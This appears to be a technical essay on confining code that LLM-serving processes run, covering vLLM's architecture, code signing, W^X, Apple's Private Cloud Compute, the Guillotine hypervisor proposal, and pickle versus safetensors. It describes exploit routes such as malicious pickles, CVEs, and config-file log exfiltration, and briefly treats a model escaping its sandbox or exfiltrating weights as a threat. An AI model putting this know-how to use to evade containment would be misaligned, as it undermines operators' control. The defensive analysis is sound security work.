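# Confining the code that model-serving processes can execute

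## What a model-serving process runs and how an operating system limits it

A large language model is stored on disk as files containing numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model outputs, but they do nothing until a program loads them and computes with them. A serving process is a running program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. The software inside it that turns input into output is called an inference engine; vLLM and llama.cpp are two open-source examples.

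Serving processes often run on machines that hold valuable weights, customers' conversations and credentials for other systems, so an attacker gains a lot by making one execute code of his choosing. Operating systems have long had ways to restrict what a program can execute, but engineers developed most of them for browsers, phones and ordinary servers. They suit a serving process poorly because it may compile new code while it runs, does most of its arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), and produces text that other software may execute.

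### The path of a request

The vLLM engine divides the work of answering a chat request among several operating-system processes, which its *Architecture Overview* describes. An API server process receives the request over HTTP, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number), and sends the numbers through a socket to the engine core process. A scheduler in that process groups requests into batches and manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the engine from recomputing the earlier text for every new token. GPU worker processes, one for each GPU, load the weights and run the model.

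A server that splits one model over four GPUs therefore runs six processes, and one that runs four copies of a model over eight GPUs has seventeen. "Serving process" here covers all of these processes. AMD's *ATOM architecture guide* describes the same separation between a user-facing interface, engine cores and GPU workers, so the layout is not unique to vLLM.

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces what the workers and the engine core do in the code of August 2025. Before the first request, a worker builds the model's architecture, loads the weights and, optionally, compiles the model with torch.compile, a compiler in the machine-learning library PyTorch. It then makes a trial run to measure how much GPU memory remains for the cache. Unless the operator turns the feature off, the worker also records CUDA graphs, which are fixed sequences of GPU work that the engine can replay with less overhead.

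The engine then repeats a loop of three stages. First, the scheduler selects the requests for this step. The workers then run a forward pass, one trip through the model's layers, and sample a token from the resulting probabilities. Finally, the engine appends the token to the request, converts it to text (detokenization) and checks whether to stop, for instance because the output has reached its length limit. The first pass or passes process the whole prompt. Each later pass normally needs only the newest token, because the cache holds the rest.

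In the example in vLLM's *Tool Calling* guide, the model has no weather data, so the client's request describes a function, get_weather, that takes a place and a unit as arguments. The model only produces text, which names this function and gives "San Francisco, CA" and "fahrenheit" as arguments. A parser in the engine finds the call in the text and returns it to the client in structured form, and the client's own program runs the function. NVIDIA's serving software, Dynamo, also leaves it to the application to execute the function, according to NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*.

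The vLLM engine can also run the tool-calling loop itself for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. It parses each tool call and invokes the tool, and one of the available tools is a Python interpreter.

### Where code enters

Most of the code in a serving process comes with the installation: the engine, the Python interpreter, PyTorch, and whatever the container image already held. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic on keeping weights and user data secret during inference, treats all of this third-party content as a risk, since a bug or a planted change in any part of it can compromise the program. It recommends starting with an empty base image and adding only the libraries the program needs. It also warns that an attacker who controls the machine that builds the image can insert code into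 it before anyone runs it.

Much of an engine is Python source, which the interpreter reads from files and runs. More of these files can be added after installation. An operator can give vLLM a Python file with a new tool-call parser when starting the server, and vLLM also accepts plugins. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, the server loads every general plugin it finds unless the operator restricts the set, and these plugins run in every worker process. Plugins that add web addresses to the server load only if the operator names them, and the developers ask operators to treat them as part of the server's trusted code.

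The model repository is the folder in which someone publishes a model. It holds weights, configuration, tokenizer files and sometimes Python code for an architecture that isn't built into the engine. vLLM has a setting that lets the operator refuse to run such code, but from version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0 it did not always work. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* (an entry in the US government's vulnerability database), two of vLLM's own files hardcoded the permission, so a malicious repository could execute code on a server even when the operator had refused. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), a notice of the same flaw, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. A weights file can also carry code if it uses pickle, Python's object-storage format, which can call functions while the file is loading.

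When a model-serving process starts, torch.compile and Triton, a compiler for GPU programs, generate code tailored to the model and the hardware. vLLM saves the results in a cache directory for the next start. It loads the cache without cryptographically checking its integrity, and some of the cached formats can execute arbitrary code, so anyone who can write to the directory may have a second way to run code in the serving process. vLLM's developers tell operators to protect the directory as carefully as the installation itself.

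GPU kernels are programs that run on the graphics processor, a separate device with its own memory. Some ship inside libraries, and the run-time compilers produce others. The worker process hands them to the GPU's driver. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list as a risk a flaw that lets an attacker load an additional program onto the accelerator and read confidential memory from there.

The last source of code is the model's own output. When an operator enables the demonstration Python tool for gpt-oss, the model's code runs in a Docker container by default. A setting whose name begins with "dangerously" makes vLLM run the code on the same machine without that container. The *GPT-OSS* guide for SGLang, another open-source engine, describes the same choice and default. vLLM's container has no network isolation unless someone adds it, so the model's code may be able to reach internal services, including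 the cloud provider's metadata service, which provides credentials on many clouds.

vLLM also has a web endpoint for replacing the model's weights, meant for training, and the server's API key does not protect it. Someone who reaches the endpoint can change everything the model outputs without adding code or altering any program on the machine.

### Pages, system calls and the walls between programs

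An operating system gives each process its own range of memory addresses and divides it into pages, commonly four kilobytes each. For every page, the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, records whether the process may read it, write to it or execute instructions from it. The processor checks these permissions on every access. A program's instructions normally sit in pages that are readable and executable, and its working data in pages that are readable and writable. Model weights in main memory count as data. If the process tries to execute an instruction from a data page, the processor raises a fault and the kernel normally ends the process.

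A process can compute freely within its own memory, but it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, connect to another machine, start a program or change the permissions of a memory page. A GPU worker needs system calls to open the weights file and to set up the GPU through its driver. The kernel can refuse any system call, so system calls are the natural place to restrict what a process does.

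Ordinary processes on one machine have separate memory but share the kernel, and usually much of the file system and the network. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, network and other processes. It still shares the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel can let a process inside the container take over the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machine with support from the processor, and an attacker who has taken over the virtual machine's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a virtual device to get out.

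Confidential computing protects the code and data inside an isolated environment from the host, rather than the host from the code. Hardware can isolate a process, a container or a whole virtual machine so that even the host's kernel cannot read its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that isolating a whole virtual machine brings an operating system and its services inside the protected boundary, which gives attackers more to target.

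### Three controls and what escapes them

Write-xor-execute (W^X) is the rule that a page of memory may be writable or executable, but not both at once. It counters an old attack in which a program copies an overlong input past the end of the space reserved for it, and the attacker diverts the processor to machine instructions in that input. Under W^X those instructions cannot run because they are in a writable page. The rule covers only machine instructions on the main processor. It does not stop a malicious Python script, because the script stays in a data page and only the interpreter's own code needs to be executable. Nor does it stop an attacker from chaining together fragments of instructions already in executable pages, which requires no new code. In its plain form, W^X also lets a process write to a page and then make it executable, which is how a run-time compiler can work within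 the rule, though stricter systems forbid this switch.

Code signing allows a program to run only if a trusted key has signed it or if its hash is on a signed list. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. With attestation, the hardware signs a report of which software a machine has loaded, and a remote party checks the report before sending private data or a decryption key. Both methods establish which code is present, but not whether it is free of bugs or what it will do with the next input. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the attested program is a generic loader that can serve many different models without modification, so replacing a harmless model with a harmful one would leave the program's hash unchanged. To detect the swap, the operator would have to measure the weights as well.

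Sandboxing limits the files, network connections, devices and system calls a process can use. On Linux, for example, a filter called seccomp can reject chosen system calls before the kernel acts on them. A sandbox does not control what the process computes, and it does little to control the content of the traffic it allows. A serving process must read the model's weights and send replies to clients, so an attacker who controls it can send the weights out in pieces inside ordinary-looking replies without making a forbidden system call.

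### Who might attack

Whoever supplies the model file can attack most directly, because the engine opens files that they wrote. They do not need access to the server, only an operator who downloads their model. The flaw in vLLM's refusal setting helped this kind of attacker.

An attacker who can only send requests has fewer options, but the server processes more than text prompts. The API server decodes images and audio from clients, and for some tool calls a third-party library compiles a grammar from a schema in the client's request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name parsing bugs as a route to arbitrary code execution. There is also some evidence of how well the engines handle ordinary traffic. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates streams of valid, overlapping requests and watches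 for crashes, stalls, slowdowns and corrupted output. They ran it for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang with a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, though their breakdown by type adds up to 13, and the engines' developers confirmed 10. In seven of the confirmed cases, the engine mixed up or corrupted state that it should have kept separate. In one example, a user's answer contained a value from somebody else's request. Another request pattern made unrelated users wait 1,361 times as long for their first token, then stalled their requests completely.

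None of the failures that Zhao and colleagues describe let the attacker execute code, but this is at best slightly reassuring because their tool did not test for that. Their results do show that well-formed requests can break the separation between users inside one process, which page permissions and sandboxes do not enforce.

The third attacker is the model itself. Its weights may come from a hostile trainer, or its training may have gone wrong unnoticed. Even a well-trained model can be vulnerable to prompt injection, which vLLM's developers warn about, in which text that the model reads contains instructions that steer its output. In each case, the model outputs only tokens, which affect the machine only to the extent that another program acts on them.

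Pattern Labs and Anthropic also treat the machine's operator as a possible attacker, because in their setting the model's owner, the user and the cloud provider do not trust one another. Sandboxes do not protect against an operator, who controls them, but attestation is designed for this case.

### Three positions

One approach is to run only code that someone has approved in advance, as Apple does on its Private Cloud Compute servers. Another is to use only model files that cannot execute code when loaded, which means giving up pickle. The third is to assume that the serving process will eventually be compromised and to isolate it with tools such as gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between a program and the real one, or microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels.

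An operator can combine them, but they part on four questions:

- whether an inference engine can do without run-time compilation, which creates code that nobody has approved
- whether any of these controls reach the programs that run on the GPU
- whether control of code restrains a process at all when its weights determine how it behaves
- whether a sandbox holds when the model writes the code that runs inside it

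## First position: run only code approved in advance

The operator lists every program and library a machine may execute and has the operating system refuse everything else. The list is finite, so people can audit it before anything runs. A library that a hostile publisher hid in a model folder will not load. An attacker who takes over the engine through a parsing bug cannot bring in his own tools or leave behind a program to run at the next restart.

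The list also makes attestation useful. Because it prevents a machine from loading new code at will, a signed report of what the machine has loaded covers everything it can execute. Without that restriction, the machine could load other code after the report was signed, so a customer would learn little from the report.

### Why signing and write-xor-execute need each other

The kernel checks code signatures when a process starts a program or loads a library from a file. This check does not cover code that was never in a file. An attacker who controls a signed engine through a memory bug can write machine instructions into an ordinary data page and ask the kernel to make the page executable. The kernel has no file to hash, and it grants the request unless another rule forbids it.

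W^X has the opposite gap. The attacker can save a library to disk and make the process load it. The kernel puts the library in pages that are executable and never writable, which W^X allows. The documentation for systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux distributions, warns that a service can get around systemd's own W^X setting if it can write to a file system that allows execution or create a file that exists only in memory.

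With both controls in force, a process can load new machine instructions only from a file that the kernel has checked. This requires the strict form of W^X, which forbids changing memory from writable to executable. An attacker who chains together fragments of approved code then has to build the whole attack from them, because he can't take the usual shortcut of using a short chain to make a page of his own instructions executable.

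### Enforcement on Linux

Linux has all the parts of such a system, but an operator has to assemble them. SELinux, a security module that checks what each process does against a central policy, can control which memory a process makes executable. A process needs the execmem permission to make memory not backed by a file executable, or to map a private copy of a file as both writable and executable. It needs the execmod permission to make a private copy of a file executable after changing it. A process with neither permission cannot write code into memory and then run it there. Since Linux 6.3, released in 2023, a process can also give up these abilities for itself and its children with a single system call.

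The kernel offers two ways to detect tampering with files. The first, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only disk volume. It hashes every block, then hashes the hashes, and so on up to a single root hash. The kernel checks each block against this tree when it reads it, so reading an altered block fails. The second, fs-verity, does the same for single files on a volume that is otherwise writable. Neither restricts which programs can run, so a program that an attacker puts in a temporary folder outside the protected volume would still run.

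Whether a file may run depends on a policy. The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can record the hash of each file before a process uses it, and a security chip can let a remote party verify the record. IMA can also block files that lack a valid signature. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), added to the kernel in version 6.12 in November 2024, builds on dm-verity and fs-verity. An operator can write a policy under which the kernel executes a file only if it comes from a dm-verity volume with a trusted signature, has an approved fs-verity hash, or was part of the verified boot image.

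According to the kernel documentation, IPE cannot verify executable memory that has no file behind it, including the output of run-time compilers. An operator who wants to run only approved code therefore needs to use IPE and also deny the execmem permission. But policies commonly grant execmem to programs that contain a run-time compiler, as many inference engines do.

### Trust caches

Apple ships the two halves as one system. Apple's *Trust caches* describes the central data structure, a sorted list of hashes for the programs and libraries on the operating system's signed volume. Each entry is the hash of a code directory, a summary that the signing tool makes of the file. When a program starts, or when a running process maps more executable code, the system extracts the code directory, hashes it and looks up the hash in the list.

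The machine verifies the trust cache as part of its boot chain, so an attacker can't simply add an entry. The owner of a Mac can turn enforcement off by choosing a more permissive security setting at boot. That is reasonable for a personal computer, but a server that allowed it would give its users very little protection.

### Private Cloud Compute, from boot to request

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the fullest deployed example of this position. It handles requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone or a Mac. Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes servers that Apple builds around its own processors. Each server contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds keys the main processor cannot extract. With Secure Boot, each stage of the startup software verifies the next before handing over control. The servers run a cut-down version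 of the operating system on Apple's phones and computers.

All code that runs on a PCC server must be in a trust cache that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave loads the cache, and nobody can change it while the machine is running. Apple states that this also prevents processes from creating JIT mappings, which are regions of memory that a process can fill with new instructions and then execute. On iPhones, Apple allows these mappings mainly for browser engines, which compile the scripts on web pages. No process on a PCC server gets one, so neither the inference engine nor an attacker inside it can produce new machine code for the main processor.

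Apple also left out remote shells and interactive debuggers. Signing would stop an administrator with a shell from loading unapproved programs, but the administrator could still do a great deal with the approved ones. For the same reason, Apple left out a general logging system, and only types of log entries specified and audited in advance can leave the machine.

Apple publishes measurements of every PCC software release in an append-only log, from which it can't remove an entry unnoticed. Before sending a request, a user's device compares each server's attestation with the log, and it encrypts the request's key only for servers running a listed release. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update has replaced it. To run a program that copied users' requests, Apple would have to enter that program in the public log, where researchers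 could later find it.

A closed set of code can still contain bugs, so Apple adds other protections. The layers that control inference are written in Swift, which rules out many memory errors. The system does the initial processing of each request in a separate address space and periodically recycles the address spaces that hold user data.

The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the announcement in the week it appeared, before Apple had released any code. Trail of Bits' *PCC* considers two of the company's earlier attacks. One loads a hostile library into ONNX Runtime, a widely used engine. The other, Sleepy Pickle, uses Python's dynamic features to change a model's weights as the model loads. Signing all code and using a compiled language should stop both. The reviewers also welcome the absence of run-time compilation, which they call a steady source of code-execution vulnerabilities.

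Apple wrote a new machine-learning stack in Swift to get these properties. Someone who runs vLLM can't get the same result by changing a few settings, because vLLM is largely Python and normally compiles code when it starts.

### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to hardware it doesn't own. Some new Apple Intelligence features, including complex reasoning and tool use, now run on Google Cloud with NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the five core requirements "remain exactly the same" and only the implementation is new. Intel's TDX technology isolates each virtual machine from its host, NVIDIA's confidential-computing features do the same on the GPU, and Google's Titan chip provides the root of trust for the boot process. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built an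 open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect it.

The public statements do not settle whether the ban on run-time code also applies on Google Cloud. One of the unchanged requirements forbids any way to enlarge privileged access while a server is running, which the 2024 announcement illustrates with "such as by loading additional software". This is narrower than a ban on all new code, because a compiler inside the engine can run without enlarging anyone's privileges. In 2024, Apple promised that nobody could create JIT mappings on its own servers. Apple does not repeat that promise for Google Cloud or mention trust caches there, and neither do Patil and Lagar-Cavilla.

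It is also absent from the coverage of the keynote that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, gave later that month. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that he ranked cloud AI systems on four levels, with criteria such as measured boot, public logs and defences against supply-chain tampering.

TDX measures what a virtual machine loads, but a program inside the machine can still make memory executable if the guest operating system allows it, so the hardware alone does not enforce the ban. Apple writes that a dedicated process "within its own namespace" parses incoming network data. Namespaces are a Linux feature, so the guest may well be Linux, in which case Apple would need something like the combination of IPE and SELinux described above. The usual software for NVIDIA's GPUs also compiles a lot of code at run time,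 so a ban would disrupt more there than on Apple's own servers.

For Google Cloud, Apple promises that its devices will trust only software it has cryptographically approved, and that it will publish all the binaries. It also said that the protections would reach full strength gradually over a summer preview period. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Apple keeps its own servers running in parallel and plans to update its security guide later in the year. So far, the explicit ban covers only the servers with Apple processors.

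### Guillotine: locking the page tables from outside

On ordinary processors, the kernel runs on the same cores as the programs it restrains, and an attacker who takes over the kernel can lift the restrictions on executable pages. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes moving control of these restrictions to other hardware. The paper considers a model that might deliberately try to escape its sandbox, and calls for a hypervisor that such a model can neither inspect nor alter.

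Their machine has two kinds of processor core. Model cores run the model's software, including any operating system it needs. Hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor and have their own memory, which is not physically connected to the model cores. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power.

It can also configure the model core's memory-management unit, the circuit that enforces page permissions, so that the model cannot create executable pages or write to existing ones. Mickens and colleagues expect this to add little overhead, because the circuit only has to store the start and end of the valid executable regions and reject any page-table entry that would make memory outside them executable. They compare it to Kernel Integrity Protection, which Apple already builds into its processors. The hypervisor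 cores lock their own memory in the same way once their software has loaded.

Model cores can't access devices directly. To use the network, a disk or a GPU, the model writes a request into a shared region of memory and interrupts a hypervisor core, which examines the request and carries it out if it seems reasonable. Before an operator loads a model, a control terminal uses attestation to verify that the chip and the hypervisor are genuine.

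This lock is the strongest version of W^X among the systems discussed here, because even a fully compromised kernel on the model's side can't undo it. However, it is a workshop proposal that would require new processors to be designed. The lock doesn't verify that the code present at the start was good, so an operator would still need signing or an audit. An engine that compiles code while serving requests could not run on a locked core. Mickens and colleagues also hope the lock will stop a model from improving itself, but that depends on how much of the model's behaviour comes from its code.

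### Approved code as a condition for getting the weights

The research organisation RAND makes a similar recommendation, but starts from a different concern, the theft of weights. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models whose theft would be most dangerous and whose attackers might be leading states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND asks at those levels that code inside the protected environment be "prespecified, audited, and signed", and that the audit establish that the code uses the weights only as the AI workload requires and does not leak them.

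Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to enforce this with a key server. The operator stores the weights encrypted. When the protected program starts, it sends the key server an attestation that contains a fresh public key. The server compares the attestation's measurements with the approved ones and, if they match, encrypts the decryption key for the weights so that only this program can read it. An altered program can still start, but it doesn't receive the key. The control depends on the key server's policy, and they warn that someone who steals an administrator's cloud account may be able to edit that policy and decrypt the weights.

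An approved hash also doesn't help if the machine runs a different program from the one the auditors read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the source open to everyone whose secrets are at stake, and they describe ways to tie the source to the binary. The cleanest is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file and can compare it with the published one. Without that, analysts can use specialised tools to compare the binary with the source, which is slower and less certain. The parties can also rely on a ready-made program that a third party has built and checked by one of these methods. The build tools need protection too. A 2016 Black Hat conference talk showed that one build process for protected programs downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

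A buyer should check what a supplier means by attestation. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a security guide, also uses the word for assurances about a model's performance, fairness and transparency. Its listed products range from Intel's and AMD's hardware protections to software for managing compliance documents, which cannot stop a machine from running unapproved code.

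### A signed interpreter runs unsigned scripts

The most damaging objection to a closed set of code, at least for today's inference engines, is that an approved interpreter can run unapproved scripts. Neither code signing nor W^X stops these scripts, because to the kernel the interpreter is a permitted program reading data. An operator who signs the Python interpreter has in effect approved every Python script that anyone can get onto the machine, and an attacker can do nearly everything in Python that he could do in machine code. IPE's developers list this among the limits of their system.

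Apple addresses the problem of interpreted code on its own PCC servers with a serving stack written in Swift. Linux has had a more general solution since version 6.14, released in March 2025. An interpreter can open a script and pass it to the execveat system call with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag. The kernel then applies the checks it would apply before executing the file, including those of security modules that support the flag, and returns the result without running anything. Each process has two settings for how strict the interpreter should be. Under the first, it should refuse files that fail the check, and under the second, it should also refuse code that arrives by other routes, such as the command line.

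The kernel cannot force an interpreter to request the check or obey the result. The scheme works only if the developers of each interpreter add the call and the operator signs only interpreters that make it. The kernel's source includes a toy interpreter as a demonstration, but the standard Python interpreter did not make the call when the kernel added the flag. Since version 3.8, Python has had a hook that the import system uses whenever it opens a code file, and an operator who builds a custom interpreter could attach the check there. So far, the feature changes nothing for an ordinary installation of vLLM.

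Even if Python fully supported the approval checks, a gap would remain, because its built-in function exec can run a string held in memory, without a file. A malicious pickle file can call exec or start an approved program, using only functions that come with the signed interpreter. Signing and W^X therefore protect an engine written in a compiled language much better than one written in Python. An operator who wants comparable protection for a Python engine has to keep hostile data away from the interpreter.

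### Configuration that nobody measured

Configuration files also affect what approved programs do, and a flaw in PCC shows how much an attacker can do through configuration files alone. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record, published on 18 May 2026, describes a path-handling error that could let an attacker in a privileged network position leak sensitive information. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* gives the details, based on an account by the researcher, Drinor of Sentry Security.

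The error was in darwin-init, the first ordinary program to start on a PCC server. It runs with full privileges, and it downloads and installs signed software packages before the server begins its normal work. To decide how to unpack a downloaded archive, darwin-init checked the first four bytes. If they did not match one of Apple's own formats, it used a general unpacking routine, which did not check whether the file names inside led out of the destination folder. The researcher built an archive containing a valid-looking package, so that the server would finish booting, and files whose names led to a permanent folder on the data volume.

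One of these files was a configuration for splunkloggingd, the approved program that filters the server's logs and sends them out. The program starts if a configuration file is present, and with this one it sent records to an address the researcher had chosen. The records included the identifiers of the apps that made requests, token counts (which show how long a prompt was) and response times. The account does not mention the text of any prompt.

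No unsigned code ran, and the trust cache worked as designed. The attestation did not detect the alteration because it covered the installed software but not the files on the writable volume. According to Cyber Security News, a server altered in this way could look identical to a clean one, so a user's phone would have kept trusting it.

The practical damage was limited. The researcher worked only in the test environment that Apple provides, and the record lists no known exploitation and a medium severity of 6.5 out of 10. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 and paid $150,000. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists that amount as the top reward for reaching request data or other sensitive information from a privileged network position, and $100,000 for executing unattested code.

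MITRE describes the fix as better validation of paths. This blocks the way the files got in, but it doesn't by itself make attestation cover such files. The service still relies heavily on configuration. The revised contents list of Apple's security guide, as recorded by ConductAtlas, has a chapter on properties that can change while a server is running and an appendix on the programs that read them. An operator who wants to close the gap has to measure configuration files too, or build the programs so that no configuration can make them send data somewhere new.

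### What outsiders can verify

Drinor's find is decent evidence that Apple's openness works. Apple lets anyone with a suitable Mac download the PCC releases, check the log for consistency, and boot the server software in a virtual machine. The virtual machine runs the same ordinary programs as the real servers, but Apple has adapted its kernel and boot process. Apple has also published the source code of some important components, including splunkloggingd itself and the code that builds and checks attestations.

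Researchers still can't confirm everything. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on users' devices. They found that it follows the published protocol and traced the program that validates a server's attestation before a request is sent. But Apple has released only part of the source, its builds are not reproducible, and the binaries lack the names that would make them easier to read. Outsiders must therefore rely on binary analysis, the slower method by Pattern Labs and Anthropic's standard.

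Dittmar and colleagues also tested the live service by altering the tokens a device presents to prove that it may use PCC. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times. The service accepted tokens from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation describes a check that should have caught the mismatch. It also accepted a longer-lived token whose signature they had overwritten with zeros. The published source contains code to validate that signature, but the researchers conclude that the check doesn't seem to be active.

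These faults do not let anyone run code or read another user's request, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. They matter here because an auditor who read the source would have reached the wrong conclusion about the running service. The study doesn't establish why the check was inactive, but a setting outside the measured code is one possible explanation.

Other parts of the system depend on trust in Apple and its auditors. The Ernst & Young assurance report in Apple's *SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the controls over the system that provisions PCC, a process outsiders cannot observe. Trail of Bits raised a more basic concern in 2024, that Apple effectively owns the keys behind the attestations, so the attestations give a user who doubts Apple only a limited guarantee. The position is somewhat better on Google Cloud, where Apple says the software attestation for any component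 that could leak user data if compromised rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

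## Second position: make model files data that cannot run

Signing the programs on a server does little to protect an engine written in Python, because the approved interpreter will also run instructions that arrive inside a model file. A file in an inert format contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the engine has nothing to execute when it loads the file, whoever wrote it.

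A model format that cannot carry executable code closes the most direct route into a serving process, which is otherwise open to anyone who supplies a model file. It needs no special kernel or new processor, and it works with existing Python engines. Nobody has to recognise malicious files either, because loading any file in this format yields only numbers.

Three widely used projects have adopted this idea to different degrees. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, designed safetensors, a format that stores only tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights). PyTorch kept pickle but added a weights_only setting that restricts what a pickle can call. Keras, a library for building neural networks, stores a description of the whole model with its weights, and has a safe mode meant to reject the dangerous parts of that description.

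### How loading a pickle calls functions

Pickle can save almost any Python object and rebuild it later. Copying bytes is not enough to rebuild a complicated object, so a pickle file contains instructions for a very simple interpreter that keeps its intermediate values on a stack. Some instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack. One imports a Python module and looks up a function in it by name. Another calls the function with arguments from the stack.

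A programmer can set the recipe for a class with a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments:

```python
class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))
```

If someone saves a Greeting object and sends the file to a colleague, Python does the following when the colleague loads it:

1. It looks up the function print among Python's built-in functions.
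2. It puts the text "hello" on the stack and wraps it up as a set of arguments.
3. It calls print with those arguments, and "hello" appears on the screen.
4. It returns the result of the call as the loaded object.

The colleague doesn't need the Greeting class, and the file doesn't contain it. Printing a word is harmless, but the person who wrote the file chose that function and could have chosen one that deletes files or starts programs, since a normal Python installation has those too. Pickle is meant to work this way, so there is no bug to fix.

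PyTorch's save function uses pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the file is a zip archive that holds the tensors' raw numbers in separate entries, plus a pickle called data.pkl that rebuilds the tensors from them. Nearly all of a large model file is therefore already inert, and the danger comes from the small pickle.

### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Safetensors replaces the recipe with a table of contents. Hugging Face's specification begins the file with an 8-byte whole number that gives the length of the header. The header follows, in a text format called JSON, and then the numbers themselves. Take a file with a single tensor named "w", which has two rows and three columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32). Its header is:

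`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

| Position in the file | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| bytes 0–7 | 8 bytes | the header length, 64, stored as 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| bytes 8–71 | 64 bytes | the 57 characters of JSON and seven spaces |
| bytes 72–95 | 24 bytes | six numbers of four bytes each |

The seven spaces make the data start at a multiple of eight. The length appears as 40 because it is in hexadecimal, with the least significant byte first. The two offsets are measured from the end of the header, so 0 and 24 mark the last 24 bytes of the file, exactly the space needed for 2 × 3 numbers of four bytes each.

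To load the tensor, the reader checks that these figures agree and returns the 24 bytes. The format has no way to look up or call a function, so if someone changed "w" to "print", the reader would return a tensor named "print".

The reader could have bugs, but a small program is easier to get right. It is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Its source code on docs.rs shows that it rejects a header that is too large, does not start with a brace or is not valid JSON. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the size limit is 100 MB and keeps a malformed file from exhausting the machine's memory.

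An early audit, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), found that the safetensors library did not properly check the header against the size of the data, so an attacker could append arbitrary data to a file and it would still be valid. The attacker could use this to build a file that was valid in two formats at once, which two systems could read as different models. The format now requires the tensors to fill the data area without gaps. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* records that Hugging Face ordered the audit with the AI developers EleutherAI and Stability AI, and that all three then moved towards making the format their default.

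In April 2026 Hugging Face handed Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch and vLLM. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says that pickle was an acceptable risk when the field was young, but would not remain one as the open sharing of models became central to it. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026) goes further and credits the format with minimising risks from "model architectures and execution". That is too generous, because a safetensors file doesn't contain an architecture, so the code that turns its numbers into a working model has to come from somewhere else.

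### The weights_only allowlist

PyTorch could not drop pickle without breaking many existing files. Instead, since version 2.6, its loading function has used `weights_only` by default. In this mode, the loader still follows pickle's instructions, but they can call far fewer functions.

When an ordinary unpickler reads the name of a function, it imports whatever has that name. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the restricted loader instead looks the name up in a fixed dictionary, which holds tensor and storage types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and Python's OrderedDict. The Greeting file would fail at its first step because print is not in the dictionary. The loader also limits other instructions, for example by allowing items to be appended only to lists.

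These functions are enough to load a state dict, a collection of named tensors, which is what PyTorch advises people to save. They are often not enough to load a file that contains a complete model object or a custom type of tensor. The user then sees an error message with instructions for either approving the missing functions one by one or turning the restriction off, which "will likely succeed" but can let the file execute any code. Both options come with a warning to use them only if the source is trusted, but someone in a hurry may well turn the restriction off because that works at once. PyTorch recommends turning it off for old files that contain a whole model object. An operator who doesn't control the calling code can set an environment variable that forces weights_only on everywhere.

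### How the allowlist failed

*Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025), a conference talk by two Alibaba Cloud engineers, describes how they discovered the flaw CVE-2025-32434. They noticed that even with weights_only turned on, PyTorch's loading function still accepted TorchScript files, which store a model's program as well as its weights. The function passed these files to a separate TorchScript loader without checking them against the list of permitted pickle functions, so the list did not limit what the program inside could do.

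OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as vulnerable. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw by refusing to load TorchScript files when weights_only is enabled. PyTorch's documentation had called this setting safe, according to the finder's report reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), so the flaw exposed people who had followed the official advice.

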